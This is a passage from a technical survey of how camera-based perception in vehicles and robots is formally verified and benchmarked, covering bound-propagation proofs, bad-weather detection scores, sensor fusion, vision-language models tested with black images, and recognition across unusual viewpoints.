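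The bounds loosen because the method ignores how neurons are related. Let neuron p be the score above, with its range of 0.25 to 0.51. Let neuron q be p − 0.4, with negative results replaced by zero, as in many networks, so that q ranges from 0 to 0.11. If the next layer computes p − q, interval propagation gives a range of 0.14 to 0.51. The true range is 0.25 to 0.40, because when p exceeds 0.4, q equals the excess and cancels it.

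Linear bound propagation keeps the relationship between p and q by enclosing q between two straight lines, both functions of p. The upper line rises from 0 to 0.11 as p goes from 0.25 to 0.51, which gives a lower limit of 0.25 for p − q. The lower line passes through zero at p = 0.4 and may have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper limit of 0.51 for p − q, and a slope of 1 gives 0.40. The α-CROWN method adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

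If the bounds are still too loose, the software can treat p below 0.4 and p above 0.4 as separate cases. This approach, called branch and bound, can solve hard problems, but the number of cases may double with every neuron it splits. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won the annual competition for such software in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

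### Rotating and moving the camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended these proofs to changes in the camera's position and angle in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. For each pixel of the new picture, their software calculates which point of the original would appear there and blends the values of the pixels around that point. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns 1 degree to the side, the point that appears at the central pixel shifts by about 17 pixels, which could take it from a dark coat to a bright wall. Giving each pixel its own independent range of values, wide enough to cover such changes, would also allow a vast number of pictures that no camera could take.

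As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve, which the software encloses between straight lines. Sampling the curve isn't enough, because it may rise between samples, so the software also calculates the fastest rate at which the value can change. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.4 at 0 degrees and 0.5 at 1 degree, and can change by at most 0.3 per degree. Between those angles it can't exceed:

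(0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 2 + (0.3 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.60

Sampling more angles tightens this limit. The lines for all pixels depend on the same angle, so the pixels stay linked, as they did for brightness.

Moving the camera is harder to encode than rotating it, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Durand and colleagues assume a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, with nothing in front of it. The method doesn't need a flat scene when the camera only rotates about its centre, so engineers could use it for a pedestrian seen by a rotating camera but not by a moving one.

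The researchers tested classifiers from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the share of images for which they proved that the classification stays correct at every angle up to 5 degrees.

| Rotation | Handwritten digits | Small everyday photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
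| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For camera movements of up to 1 metre, they proved robustness for between 50% and 73% of the digits, depending on the direction, and again for none of the traffic signs. As the range of yaw angles widened, the share of digits proved robust fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10 degrees.

The network may still classify an unproved image correctly, because the straight lines enclose more than the true curves and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. Verification on a laptop averaged 5,324 seconds for traffic signs and 8 seconds for digits. These traffic-sign networks were already known to be fragile under small pixel changes, so the zeros don't show that sign recognition in general fails when a camera moves.

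Durand and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. They could certify only 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The classifier's developers had not trained it for robustness, and doing so would probably have improved these results.

### Proofs for detectors

A proof about a detector has to cover the positions of its boxes as well as their classes. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates bounds on the IoU for a network that draws a box around a runway. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide, and the predicted box has the correct height but its left and right edges may each be off by up to 5 pixels. The shared width is then between 30 and 40 pixels, and the combined width is between 40 and 50. Dividing the smallest shared width by the largest combined width gives an IoU of 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60,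 but no single box has both. The worst possible box is 30 pixels wide and has an IoU of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. *VerifIoU* compares the two ways of calculating the limit and finds that treating IoU as a whole works better overall. The method doesn't yet cover YOLO detectors or the step that removes duplicate boxes.

Full-size detectors have so far needed a statistical method called smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median of each box coordinate. *Detection as Regression* (2020) used this to limit how far a box can move, without retraining the detector. *COMMIT* (2024) applied it to detectors that combine a camera with lidar, a laser distance sensor. The guarantee covers the smoothed detector, not the original one, and holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Running the detector on many copies of every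 frame also takes a lot of computation for a moving car.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe tasks that indicate the scale at which researchers now attempt exact proofs:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Weights | Range to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 | Far fewer than in YOLOv2 | Limited changes to the pixels |
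| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Each pixel value by up to 1 to 15 levels |
| Indoor-object classifiers | 32 × 56 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Camera movement of about 0.01 mm or rotation of 0.00025° |
| VGG16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels |

Each traffic-sign problem had a time limit of 480 seconds, and each set of problems had a limit of six hours. The best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. That total doesn't include the YOLO, traffic-sign or VGG16 problems, which were in a separate part.

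The ranges are also far from driving conditions. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels 0.01 millimetres in about half a millionth of a second. SMIRK's images also have over 130 times as many pixels as those of the reduced YOLO detector. The YOLO task requires only that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, so a detector could satisfy it while also reporting people who aren't there.

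The verification software can itself be wrong. In the 2025 competition, the second-place tool gave five results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid on one machine and not on another. Engineers who want to rely on a proof should therefore leave a margin above the detection threshold.

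None of these proofs identifies the feature that a detector uses. Detector B, which responds to upright shapes on the stripes of a crossing, could keep the same output at every brightness and under every small rotation, because the stripes remain in the picture. To test for that shortcut, engineers could define a set of images in which the stripes gradually fade. If x is the original photograph and y is a copy without the stripes, the blend (1 − t)x + ty produces these images as t goes from 0 to 1, so the set depends on a single variable, as brightness does. A proof that the detector finds the person at every value of t would show that it doesn't need the stripes in that photograph, but the proof wouldn't cover other photographs.

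### Rain, fog and "any pedestrian"

Rain has no comparable formula. Drops streak the air, cling to the lens and make the road reflective, and each effect depends on details that a single photograph doesn't record. Uniform fog is easier to describe, because engineers who know the distance to every point need only its density. But real fog is patchy and scatters light from headlamps. Durand and colleagues class snow and lens flare as complex changes that go beyond geometric ones.

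Proving a property for any pedestrian is harder still, because the proofs above start from individual photographs and don't extend from one person to the next. Allowing every pixel to take any value would include all pedestrians, but also pictures without any texture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that such a wide set of inputs always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic.

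A generative model, a network trained to produce images, can instead define the set of images that a proof covers. In one competition task, a generator produces a camera image from five numbers: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verification software has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. Another task joins an image generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft, so the combined network has only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

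Such a proof assumes that the generator can produce every image that matters. If the generator never learned to produce a vehicle with its lights off at dusk, the proof omits that case without warning. In the distance task, the network that estimates distance was also used to train the generator, so a proof mainly shows that the two agree. To make a claim about a separate detector, engineers would have to connect it to the generator and compare the generated images with real ones.

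### Starting from a late layer

Cheng and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to prove that it never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. To do this, they described the scene by the values of neurons near the network's output rather than by pixels.

They trained a small classifier on neurons late in the network to recognise a right-hand bend. A solver then searched for values of these neurons that the classifier would accept as a right-hand bend but that would make the network steer far left. As in the proofs about concepts with CLIP, the solver ignored the earlier layers and considered only values within the range that each neuron took on the training images.

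These ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differed. A new image could still produce values outside the recorded limits, so the car needs a runtime monitor that warns when this happens.

The solver proved that the network can't steer far left when the classifier recognises a right-hand bend. It couldn't prove that the network never steers straight ahead in that situation, and the researchers suspect that the fault lies in the network itself. They also tried to train a classifier to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. The neurons in the later layers had apparently lost that information, perhaps because it wasn't necessary for choosing a path. All the images came from one stretch of a German motorway.

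The proof also depends on the small classifier, because the solver skips any bend that the classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues express the remaining guarantee as 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a bend the classifier misses. If 200 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 10 of them, γ is 0.01 and the guarantee is 99%. But the classifier has missed 5% of the bends, and at that same miss rate the guarantee would be higher if bends were rarer.

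### Perception errors inside a control loop

A single wrong output may do no harm if the next one corrects it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* calculates what happens when perception errors feed into steering. It analyses an experimental Boeing system in which TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centre line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

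The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities, which they measured on 11,108 images. The part for heading looks like this:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A model checker, a program that works through all possible sequences of events, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

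A two-step example shows how errors combine. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. With the published probabilities and control rules, there is a 26.6% chance that wrong estimates make the controller steer right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of steering right again, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit in this model. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a risk of about 1.0% that both errors happen.

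The researchers then used the rules that predict TaxiNet's mistakes as runtime guards, which discard any image that matches a rule. The guards discarded 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78% for position and from 69.99% to 76% for heading. The guards lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of failure, and in the two-step example the risk fell from about 1.0% to 0.4%. They also discarded useful images, since TaxiNet had predicted the correct heading category for 840 of the 1,983.

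These percentages don't describe a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings and five positions. The calculation also treats the errors in successive images as independent. When an image fails the guard's check, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. If each image independently had a 17.9% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. But if low sun makes one image fail, the next will probably fail too, so the real system could abort far more often.

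The researchers assume that the images in operation resemble the 11,108 in their dataset. If the weather or light changes, the error probabilities change too, and engineers have to measure them again.

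## Measuring detection in darkness, rain, fog and snow

Engineers have two ways to measure how much worse a detector performs in bad weather. They can add artificial fog to clear photographs, which keeps the scene the same but relies on a formula for the fog. They can also film on foggy days, when the fog is real but the place, the traffic and often the camera differ too. The two methods can give very different results.

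### What weather does to the sensors

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds scattered light from the droplets in front of it. In Koschmieder's law, the usual model, a camera records this brightness for a point at distance d:

I = J·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

J is the point's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.1 and the wall just behind it has a brightness of 0.5. If β is 0.02 per metre, the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15 at 50 metres and to 0.05 at 100 metres. A detector that relies on the contrast between people and their background therefore loses distant people first.

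Darkness weakens the signal, which makes the camera's own noise more visible, and lamps cause glare. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports that night was the hardest condition for its pixel-labelling (segmentation) network. It explains that fog, rain and snow dim and scatter all colours in much the same way, so they are easier to correct with one shared adjustment. Raindrops on the lens, however, can hide an object completely.

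Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness barely affects it, but droplets and snowflakes reflect part of each laser pulse before it reaches an object. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber et al., 2019) reports that lidar reached only about 25 metres when visibility fell below 50 metres. Some of the loss comes from processing. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that the standard method keeps only peaks in the returning light, which discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog.

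Radar waves scatter little in fog, but radar has low resolution. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' test car had a resolution of 1 degree, or about 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so two people walking side by side could appear as one.

### Adding corruptions to clear images

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to test images at five strengths each. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how a detector copes with unfamiliar ones. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the detector's scores over all 75 combinations, and the relative performance (rPC) compares that average with the score on clean images:

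mPC = (P₁,₁ + P₁,₂ + … + P₁₅,₅) ÷ 75

rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

Relative performance is a detector's average score on corrupted images divided by its score on clean ones. Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 points to 18.2 on everyday photographs, a relative performance of about 50%. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects, it fell from 36.4 to 12.2, a relative performance of 33%.

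A worse detector can have a higher ratio. When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN only on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, its ratio on everyday photographs rose from 50% to 66%, but its clean score fell to 21.5 and its corrupted score to 14.1. Engineers therefore need to see both scores as well as the ratio.

Testers can't judge how much a corruption will harm detection by how different the picture looks. Artificial fog changes almost every pixel but leaves local structure intact, and it harmed detection far less than impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels.

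Newer benchmarks corrupt camera and lidar data together. In the protocol of *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog alters the images and removes distant lidar points, rain removes points at random and shifts others, and snow adds false points. Night alters only the images, so by design a system that combines camera and lidar always has one intact sensor in the night test.

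*MambaFusion* (2026), a detector that combines the two sensors, scored 74.9 on clean data and averaged 68.5 over 20 types of corruption, a ratio of 91%. This ratio can't be compared directly with those of the 2019 detectors because the sensors, corruptions and task all differ. The average also obscures differences between conditions, since *MambaFusion* scored 1.7 points higher than an earlier fusion system in rain but 1.9 points lower in snow.

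### Labelling objects that annotators can't see

Real bad-weather images are harder to label than artificial ones, because someone has to label a picture that may be barely readable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, dealt with this by driving every route once in bad weather and once on a clear day, then using satellite positioning to match each bad-weather image with a clear one from the same spot. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images, divided almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow.

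Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the bad-weather image. They then used the clear image and the video from which the bad-weather image came to fill in what they had left blank and correct mistakes. A separate mask records which pixels changed between the two stages, so evaluators can check whether a network's confidence is suitably low for those pixels. Each image took 3.3 hours to label on average.

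The clear image shows where the kerb and the lamp posts are, but not where a pedestrian stood on the day of the fog, so the annotators had only the video to help them label people. Pixels that remained unclear don't count towards the score, so a network isn't penalised for missing a person whom nobody could make out. This makes the score too lenient for driving, because a car still has to avoid that person.

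Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar and radar. They labelled about 5,500 clear frames, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres) and 4,000 in rain or snow. They also recorded scenes at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres in a fog chamber, where engineers can film the same objects with and without real fog.

Most test sets of real weather are much smaller. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Foggy Driving, which has 101 images. It also notes that researchers usually report average precision rather than results at the confidence threshold a car would use.

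### Recent scores in real weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The table gives each detector's mean average precision (at an IoU of 0.5) in clear weather and the percentage of it lost in each condition.

| Detector | Clear score | Lost in fog | Lost in snow | Lost in rain | Lost at night |
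|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 16% | 19% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 24% | 35% | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues attribute these losses solely to the change in conditions. The fog results cast doubt on this because they show little or no loss, and real fog must impair detection to some degree. The clear images come from a different dataset and contain about 11 cars each, compared with four or five in the ACDC images. Cars are easier to detect in less crowded scenes, which may have hidden much of the effect of fog.

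The night column depends heavily on a few vehicles, because the score averages four classes equally and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For YOLO11m, these two classes account for 73% of the night-time loss. The result for people is more reliable because it is based on 829 examples. YOLO11m detected 55% of people in the clear images and 36% at night.

Michaelis and colleagues trained and tested their detector within BDD100K, and its performance fell by only 28% at night and less than 1% in rain. They warn that many of the "rainy" images show nothing worse than a wet road, whereas Sakaridis and colleagues kept only recordings with intense weather. The two studies also used different scoring rules and mostly different detectors, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to any one cause.

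Pixel-labelling networks show a similar order of difficulty. They are usually scored by the mean IoU over all classes (mIoU). A network in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC. In the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained on Cityscapes scored 69.2 in ACDC's fog, 59.8 in rain, 57.5 in snow and 40.3 at night.

Detectors can miss pedestrians in snow for different reasons. Detector B, which responds to upright shapes on the stripes of a crossing, would miss nearly everyone once snow covered the stripes. Detector A might miss some people because falling snow blurred their outlines. A table of results by weather would list both as losses in snow, without showing which feature failed. To tell the causes apart, engineers could compare how well each detector finds pedestrians on cleared and snow-covered crossings during the same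 snowfall.

### Whether artificial weather predicts real losses

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes. It measured the correlation between their scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and their scores on real images from ACDC, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

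| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted the ranking in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

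The overall correlation reported in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) doesn't justify its conclusion that researchers needn't collect bad-weather images. Suppose three networks score 60, 55 and 50 in artificial fog and 40, 35 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is perfect, but the artificial test overestimates every network's score in real fog by 20 points. The study also correlates the scores themselves, not the drops caused by bad weather, and a generally better network tends to score higher on both sets regardless of how much the weather lowers its score.

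Artificial corruptions help in choosing between networks and finding weaknesses with little effort, but a claim that a detector finds 93% of pedestrians in fog has to be tested in real fog.

### Remedies and their cost in clear weather

Michaelis and colleagues added repainted copies of the training images to the originals. Bijelic and colleagues tried adapting a camera detector in two ways. The first, feature alignment, trains the network to represent bad-weather images the same way as clear ones. The second uses software to turn clear training images into bad-weather ones. Scores can be compared only within a row.

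| Remedy | Bad-weather test | Clear score, before and after | Bad-weather score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted copies | Strong artificial fog | 36.4 → 36.3 | 18.7 → 26.2 |
| Repainted copies | Real night | 30.0 → 30.0 | 21.5 → 22.5 |
| Feature alignment | Real dense fog | 75.8 → 70.5 | 78.3 → 78.1 |
| Generated bad weather | Real dense fog | 75.8 → 77.8 | 78.3 → 77.0 |

The repainted copies helped much more in artificial fog than in real night images. They barely lowered the clean score on street scenes but lowered it by 1.7 points on everyday photographs. Neither kind of adaptation helped in real dense fog, even though both had used bad-weather samples from the evaluation data. Feature alignment also lowered the clear-weather score by five points.

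Adaptation has worked better for pixel labelling. Training on unlabelled ACDC images raised the *FRIEREN* network's score from 61.9 to 66.1, and *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9 on the ACDC test set. Some methods keep adjusting the network while it runs. In the survey's comparison, the best of these raised the average score from 56.7 to 60.9, but TENT, which adjusts a type of layer that the tested network doesn't have, lowered it to 54.2. These are all bad-weather scores, so engineers would have to retest an adapted network on clear images before using it.

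In *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset with artificial fog, a detector trained directly on foggy images did better than one that received images after fog removal. Standard measures of image quality didn't predict which restored images would help detection, so an image can look better to a person and still lack what the detector needs.

Engineers can also choose a different confidence threshold for each type of weather without changing the network, an approach that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines. Lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but adds false alarms, and it cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no box.

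### Cameras alone or several sensors

The case for relying on cameras is stronger than the physics of fog might suggest. Bijelic and colleagues trained comparable detectors on clear-weather data from different sensors. The table gives each detector's average precision on cars that were moderately difficult to detect. "Simple fusion" and "adaptive fusion" both combine an ordinary camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and records only the light returning from a chosen range of distances.

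| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Simple fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Adaptive fusion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The camera was the best single sensor in every condition, and in dense fog it beat simple fusion by almost ten points. A network that has learned to rely on lidar in clear weather can make errors when lidar fails. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes the same weakness in current systems that combine camera and lidar. Extra sensors can therefore worsen a car's object detection if the software can't identify which ones to ignore.

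Adaptive fusion estimates how much information each sensor provides in each part of the scene and gives less weight to those that provide less. It outperformed the camera by 9.8 points in clear weather and by 3.2 in dense fog, but it requires additional hardware and computation.

The camera's steady scores probably overstate how well it detects objects in bad weather. Bijelic and colleagues caution that scenes in bad weather can be simpler, with fewer cars hidden behind others. The camera did slightly better in dense fog than in clear air. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, another real dataset, by the condition of the camera image. In nine, snow, rain or fog blocked the whole image and no object was visible, so no training could make a camera detector find a car in it.

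Radar may still work in these conditions. The radar in Bijelic and colleagues' study scored poorly, but it reported at most 100 targets, and newer 4D radars also measure height. On K-Radar, *DinoRADE* (2026) found that methods using only lidar and cameras degraded substantially in bad weather, whereas those combining radar with a camera largely maintained their performance. Some radar methods scored higher in bad weather than in good, which the researchers attribute to where the labelled objects happened to be.

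Artificial data gives larger differences. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), lidar with a camera did better than radar with a camera in clear weather and rain. However, it scored only 33.0 in fog, while radar with a camera reached 65.1 in sparse fog. *FogDrive* reports that adding radar helped at every fog density, but its artificial fog does not affect the radar signal, so the benefit is partly a result of how the data was made.

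On this evidence, radar is worth adding for fog, provided that the software can discount a failed sensor. A camera-only car could still be safe if it detects that its view is blocked in time to slow down or stop. Whether it does is a question for tests of whole vehicles and for the US federal inquiry into low-visibility crashes.

### Vision-language models that answer without seeing

Detectors usually fail in bad weather by missing objects, but a vision-language model (VLM) that describes the road or advises on driving can fail by giving a fluent answer with little basis in the image. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) applied low light, motion blur and black patches to Cityscapes images. They asked VLMs whether it was safe to drive on and compared the VLMs' error rates with the accuracy (mIoU) of separate pixel-labelling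 networks on the same images. They conclude that VLMs can fail severely even when pixel-labelling accuracy drops only moderately.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion:

| Images | mIoU of DeepLabV3+ | Safety errors, CLIP | Safety errors, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77% | 58% | 80% |
| Mild low light | 73% | 60% | 80% |
| Severe low light | 26% | 78% | 74% |
| Moderate blur | 59% | 24% | 89% |
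| Severe occlusion | 41% | 32% | 88% |

A fall from 77% to 26% is more than moderate, and mild low light hardly changed either VLM's answers. The best support for the conclusion comes from SegFormer, another pixel-labelling network. Its score stayed level in medium low light, while CLIP's safety errors rose from 58% to 68%.

The VLMs' safety judgements were inconsistent, and blur even made CLIP's more accurate. But both models did worse than a coin toss on clean images, so the corruptions can't explain most of their errors. A third model, Qwen2-VL, had a 100% error rate on clean images because the software could read a decision in only 4% of its answers, and the researchers counted unclear answers as wrong.

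For the DriveBench benchmark, Xie and colleagues tested 12 VLMs on clean driving images, images with 15 types of corruption and, as a control, completely black images. Corruption made people much less accurate but hardly changed most models' accuracy. The next table shows why that stability isn't reassuring. It gives accuracy on three-choice questions about how an object is moving, where guessing would score about 33%.

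| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. The first four models did about as well without a picture as with one. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, and a model could guess the likely movement from these details. Guessing is also easier when one answer is correct much more often than the others. In the dataset DriveBench builds on, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next movement, until Xie and colleagues rebalanced them.

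The last three models lost much of their accuracy, so they had been using the images. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently, but the black-image control is easy enough to repeat on any VLM. If a model is just as accurate with a black image, steady accuracy in fog is no evidence that it can detect objects in fog.

Xie and colleagues also tested questions that named the corruption, such as one about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by 8 points in snow, 9 in fog and 13 in darkness. Models given such questions more often replied that they couldn't tell from the image. The benchmark counts that reply as a mistake, although a car can respond to it by slowing down.

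## Measuring recognition across viewpoints, in vehicles and robots

Bad weather makes a scene harder to see, while a new viewpoint changes which surfaces the camera sees at all. A detector that finds a car from behind in rain and fog may still miss the same car lying on its roof. Four changes can alter the view of an object:

- The object changes its pose, as when a pedestrian falls.
- The camera changes its position or angle, as when a manufacturer moves it from a car to a truck.
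- The distance changes, so the object appears larger or smaller.
- Something in front of the object hides part of it (occlusion).

To measure one of these effects, engineers have to hold the other three constant. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a person 1.7 metres tall as 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 10 = 170 pixels high at 10 metres and about 21 pixels high at 80 metres. If a parked car hides the lower half of the nearer person, 85 pixels remain, four times the height of the distant person in full view. Engineers could learn little about occlusion by comparing these two people, because their distances also differ.

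### Views that ordinary datasets leave out

People photograph things from convenient angles. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of 3D models, notes that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it, and finds the same habit in ImageNet. Driving datasets record ordinary traffic, in which overturned vehicles and people lying on the road are rare, and their cameras are usually mounted in one position.

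The same gap affects low-mounted cameras. In *Omobot*, Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues (2024) built a home robot that looks for people who have fallen, using a camera 15 centimetres above the floor. Its detector was trained on photographs taken at about human height. When the researchers warped the robot's images to imitate a camera at 1.5 metres, the accuracy of fall detection rose by 6% for a small version of the detector and by 12% for a large one. They hadn't changed the detector, so the viewpoint must have caused some of its errors. But the warp is exact only for flat surfaces, and it can't restore anything hidden from the low camera.

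Photographing an object under every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. *Pose Augmentation* (2020) reports that the iLab-20M dataset has 1,320 pictures of each toy vehicle on each background, covering 11 cameras × 8 turntable angles × 5 kinds of lighting × 3 focus settings. The 704 toys account for almost 22 million images in total, but none show a real street.

### Objects in random poses

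Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, instead used computer graphics to render 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, at random angles and positions. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, named the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses. It was right 83.23% of the time on objects rendered from views common in photographs, so poor rendering can't explain the failure. A tilt of about 8 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right could cause an error.

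The random poses behind the 3.09% figure included objects upside down and far away, and the correct answers clustered close to the camera. The figure therefore mixes the effects of pose and distance, and it isn't an estimate of how often a car would fail to recognise a bus.

The researchers also reported that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled another classifier, AlexNet. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this is weak evidence that the two networks share particular weaknesses. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

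Training AlexNet on the difficult poses cut its error on the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects it hadn't trained on, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Engineers who test a retrained detector on the vehicles used for retraining could therefore greatly overestimate the improvement.

ObjectNet, released in 2019, tested classifiers on real photographs of objects from unusual views. It has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Classifiers did about 40 to 45% worse on it than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that some of the drop came from giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of the individual objects, which made it harder to pick out the right object.

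*Objaverse* compared how often a classifier recognised an object from one random angle with how often it succeeded from at least one of 12. The large gap between these figures overstates the effect of rotation. A classifier that was right 20% of the time by luck would be right at least once in 12 attempts for 93% of objects (1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93).

Distance causes errors even when the same side of the object stays in view. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator moved objects back and forth in front of a humanoid robot, and the classifiers failed mainly when the objects were far away. The researchers attribute this to training on photographs in which the object fills much of the picture.

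### Searching for the worst view

Testing random views measures average performance, but a search can look for the views that cause the most errors. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such a search starting from ordinary photographs. Their software cut out the object, built a 3D version, then turned, moved or resized it and blended it back into the background. In each of 15 rounds, the software tried a batch of changes and concentrated the next batch around those that most reduced a vision-language model's performance. A separate network penalised unnatural pictures.

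The table gives accuracy for two models. OpenCLIP had to name the object, while GPT-4o answered questions about a different set of images.

| Images | OpenCLIP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.0% | 75.4% |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 56.3% |
| Samples from the worst region found | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| Centre of that region | 18.0% | 50.3% |

Random changes alone lowered OpenCLIP's score by 35 points. The editing itself may have caused some of this drop, but the main comparison includes no objects rebuilt in their original pose, which would be needed to measure that effect. The search made little further difference to GPT-4o, perhaps because the researchers had to run it on another model's encoder.

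To check that the poses themselves caused errors, Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the same poses. OpenCLIP recognised all the objects in their natural poses, none in the generated images, and recognised them in 51.3% of the filmed frames. Unusual poses therefore do cause errors, but using generated images roughly doubled the measured error rate.

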